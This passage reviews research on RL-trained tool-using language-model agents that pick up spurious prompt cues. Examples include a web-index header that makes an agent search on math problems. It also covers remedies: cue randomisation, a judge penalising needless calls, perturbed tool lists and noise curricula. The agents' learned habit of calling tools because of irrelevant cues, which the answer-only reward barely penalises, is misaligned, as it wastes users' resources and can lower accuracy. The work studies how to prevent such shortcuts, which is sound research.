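Yang and colleagues trained on 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, where a web search helps, and 500 mathematical questions from DeepMath, where a Python interpreter does. In each run, they added one cue to every question in one set and none to the other. The cue was irrelevant to whether a question needed the tool.

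The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a relative of PPO that has no value network. The model answers each question several times, here eight, and the algorithm gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is that answer's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the group's standard deviation. A correct final answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. Training lasted 30 steps of 64 questions, or about two passes through the data.

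The researchers tested the agent on each question with and without the cue and compared how often it called the tool. The table covers agents that had seen a search-related cue on the factual questions. The test questions are mathematical, so searching does not help. They come from DeepMath and from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that was not in training.

| Cue | DeepMath: searches with / without cue | Rise | GSM8K: searches with / without cue | Rise |
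|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header naming a web index as the source | 22.6% / 2.7% | 19.9 points | 40.1% / 0.9% | 39.2 points |
| Instruction to put the answer inside tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | 21.7 points | 9.5% / 0.0% | 9.5 points |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 7.7 points | 21.3% / 1.2% | 20.1 points |

The same cues raised searching by at most 0.4 points in the untrained model and 1.8 points in agents trained without a cue, so training on the tagged questions created the link between the cues and searching.

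These searches can have little effect on accuracy. With the web-index header, the agent searched on 40% of the GSM8K questions, and its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the header. A reward based only on the final answer is therefore almost unaffected by such a habit.

The answer instruction did more harm, lowering accuracy on GSM8K from 93.4% to 81.6%. The search rate was 9.5%, so searching couldn't explain the whole drop even if every search had led to a wrong answer. Agents trained without a cue lost no accuracy on GSM8K. Perhaps the agent had learned to treat any question with this instruction as factual and answered with less working, though Yang and colleagues didn't test that.

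Cues related to code had almost no effect. The experimenters attached a notebook-cell header, a "code" tag or the first line of a Python script to the mathematical questions, then counted needless Python calls on factual questions. On Natural Questions, the notebook header changed the rate of needless calls by −0.3 points and the code tag by +0.7. The script line raised it by 5.2 points, but also by 4.1 points in an agent trained without a cue.

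### Competence and the meaning of the cue

To explain the difference, Yang and colleagues argue that an agent associates a cue with a tool only when it has learned to use that tool well. During training, validation accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%.

Code cues might also have failed because they don't suggest the Python tool strongly enough. Yang and colleagues swapped the cues to separate these explanations. Search cues on the mathematical questions caused no clear increase in needless Python calls. Code cues on the factual questions, where the agent did learn to search, raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. They conclude that competence makes the shortcut possible and that a cue whose meaning fits the tool makes the shortcut much stronger.

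The evidence for the role of meaning is fairly direct, because the task and the tool stayed the same while the cue changed. The evidence for the role of competence is weaker, because it compares a task the agent learned with one it didn't, and the two also differ in subject, tool and how much the tool helps. A model that can already solve many problems without Python gets little extra reward for calling it, so it may not learn to associate the cue with tool use. Training for longer, until the agent improves at mathematics, would be a better test. Each condition also had only one random seed.

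### Making the cue less reliable

In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues varied what share of the questions with the answer instruction were factual. This is equivalent to jitter if half of all training questions carry the instruction. Suppose the trainer starts with the instruction on every factual question and no others. Then, for each question of either type, the trainer decides with probability $q$ to toss a coin, which determines whether the question carries the instruction. A question with the instruction is then factual with probability $1 - q/2$. The table adds the equivalent $q$ and the information that the instruction gives about the type of question.

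| Factual share of questions with the cue | Equivalent $q$ | Bits about the question type | Rise on DeepMath | Rise on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.53 | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 0.4 | 0.28 | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.03 | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

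The full redraw, in the last row, removed nearly all of the effect, even though needless searches seem to lose little reward. One likely reason is that the untrained model almost never searched on mathematical questions, so when it answered a tagged one correctly, training reinforced answering without a search.

These results favour jitter, but the test was narrow. Yang and colleagues used only one cue and one run per row, and didn't randomise the web-index header, which had the largest effect. The threshold between 70% and 80% may well move with another seed. Whenever the share was below 100%, training also included mathematical questions with the instruction, so that combination was no longer unfamiliar in the test. The test also can't show whether an agent that has learned to ignore one tag would ignore a new one.

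After training with the 50% mixture, the instruction itself still lowered accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 52.6%, compared with a drop from 58.2% to 54.6% in the untrained model. Randomising when a cue appears removes its link with the tool but doesn't change the meaning of the instruction.

### Penalising needless tool calls

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose changing the reward and leaving the prompts unchanged. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges from the question and each tool call whether a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. Each call judged unnecessary reduces the reward by 0.5, so a correct answer with two such calls receives no reward. With this penalty, none of the three search cues increased searching on mathematical questions by more than 0.3 points. Accuracy on those questions mostly matched or exceeded that of agents trained without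 a cue, but on DeepMath with the web-index header it was 55.2% instead of 59.0%.

It is not obvious why this works. Like the penalty for square doors, this penalty can weaken the cue only if there is something to correct during training. The cue appeared only on factual questions, where searching usually helps, so the judge would have to mark some of those searches as unnecessary. This is likely, because a competent model knows many of the answers. The agent might then learn to look at the question itself, or it might just learn to search less.

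The published results don't show whether penalised agents still search when they should or have stopped searching altogether. They cover these agents only on mathematical questions, where an agent that never searched would look just as good. Accuracy on factual questions would distinguish the two. If the agents still search when they should, the penalty has an advantage over jitter because the trainer doesn't need to know which cue is spurious, although it requires a judge to assess every tool call.

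### Perturbed tool lists and unseen errors

Zhou and colleagues tested a broader kind of perturbation. Their benchmark takes 199 tasks that require a tool call and applies 22 perturbations, in four groups:

- Observation: typos and rewordings of the request or the tool descriptions.
- Action: extra tools that duplicate or resemble the right one.
- Reward: misleading names, costs or response times in the tool list.
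- Transition: a runtime error, such as a timeout, in response to the first call.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,905 examples that covered the 16 perturbations in the first three groups but not runtime errors. They trained a comparison agent from the same starting model with the same code, but on about 4,000 clean examples. Both agents scored about 64% on clean tasks. The table shows how far accuracy fell under each group of perturbations.

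| Perturbation | Trained on clean examples | Trained on perturbed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Action | 14.3 points | 14.7 points |
| Reward | 45.0 points | 33.1 points |
| Transition (absent from training) | 31.5 points | 23.1 points |

The gap narrowed by 11.9 points for reward perturbations. Part of this narrowing may come from learning the benchmark's conventions. In one example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the perturbed list adds a tool with an abbreviated name. Only the new tool is then correct under the answer key, so calling the original "capital" tool counts as an error. This perturbation is more than jitter because it changes which action earns reward.

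Zhou and colleagues also trained agents on two sets of the same size, one with all three groups of perturbations and one without reward perturbations. Accuracy on reward perturbations was 18.8% for the agent trained on clean examples, 23.0% for the agent trained on the other two groups, and 30.3% for the agent trained on all three. So training on other perturbations gave some of the benefit, but most of it required training on reward perturbations.

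The gap for runtime errors narrowed by 8.4 points, which is more surprising because the agent had never encountered one in training. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a greater tendency to try again. Going by their percentages, the agent made no second call in about 240 tests, down from 380, and made a wrong second call in about 462, up from 428.

The choice of baseline makes this result look somewhat stronger. Before any reinforcement learning, the model was correct in 37.1% of the runtime-error tests. Clean training lowered this to 32.3%, and perturbed training raised it to 41.2%. About half of the difference between the two trained agents therefore comes from the drop caused by clean training.

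Even so, the transfer is evidence that perturbed training can make an agent more robust to problems it hasn't seen, though not that the training removed a particular spurious cue. Timeout messages had not accompanied reward in training, and retrying after an error is useful whichever cues the agent follows. An agent could retry more often and still search whenever it sees a web-index header, so showing that training removed a cue would require a test with a planted cue.

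### Random formats and irrelevant text

In an older study, *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) randomised the prompt format itself. They wrote the same information in four layouts, including one with XML-style tags and one in ordinary sentences, and trained small language models with PPO in two text environments. Agents trained on one layout lost more than 30% of their success on some of the others. Drawing one of the four layouts at random for each episode made performance more even, but it didn't reach the best single-layout results.

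The next test used a fifth layout on household tasks. Agents trained on random layouts succeeded in 77%, 80% and 66% of episodes for three models of increasing size. Training the policy on one layout with an added contrastive loss did better, at 92%, 86% and 76%. This loss pulls together the internal representations of the same situation in different layouts and pushes apart those of different situations.

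The smallest model's representations suggest why. For the same situation in two layouts, their similarity was 0.38 before training and 0.37 after training on all four layouts, where 1 means identical direction. The contrastive loss raised it to 0.81. Training on random layouts had taught the agent to act well in each layout without making it represent them alike. This resembles the shallow invariance that Moskalev and colleagues found in image classifiers, and it is a reason to try a consistency loss alongside random tags.

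*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant text to the observations in a random half of training episodes. In a household task, for example, the added text described a monitor showing a shopping page. The state and reward stayed the same, so this fits the definition of jitter. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on one environment at a time and tested on others. Success rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, fell in three and stayed level in one. For one of the two starting models, the paper reports overall gains of 32.6%, 35.5% and 42.5%, but its own formula and success rates give about 20%, 22% and 30%.

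The gains come mostly from less forgetting. After training on household tasks, for example, success in an online shop fell from 34.4% to 15.2% without the extra text and to 23.8% with it. The extra text was a distraction, never a usable cue, so the experiment is closer to varying the background colour in KAGE-Bench than to moving the light.

Too much noise can undo the benefit. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, made user requests vague or inconsistent and gave the agent failed, incomplete or misleading tool outputs. They limited noise to half of the attempts at each task and increased it as the agent improved. On simulated food-delivery tasks with Qwen3-8B, this gave the best results, while noise in every attempt was worse than none:

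| Training | Success with noise | Success without noise |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in up to half of attempts | 21.50% | 22.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |

They also changed how GRPO compares attempts, which matters when one group mixes clean and jittered prompts. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of clean attempts and 20% of noisy ones, in equal numbers. In one pooled group, every success has an advantage of 1. If the algorithm normalises the two kinds separately, a clean success has an advantage of 0.5 and a noisy one has 2, so the rarer noisy success counts four times as much. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a large model with a similar curriculum of instruction and tool noise.

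Developers disagree about whether to vary the format of tool calls. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes mid-training, a stage before reinforcement learning, that used nine combinations of formats for listing and calling tools. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) states that models became more robust to format changes as the number of templates in training increased. *ACLArena* (2026) instead converts every task to one format, on the grounds that several syntaxes for the same operation fragment the training signal and make skills harder to transfer between tasks. A single format is reasonable if the developer also controls the format after training, but risky if other people will connect the agent to their own tools.
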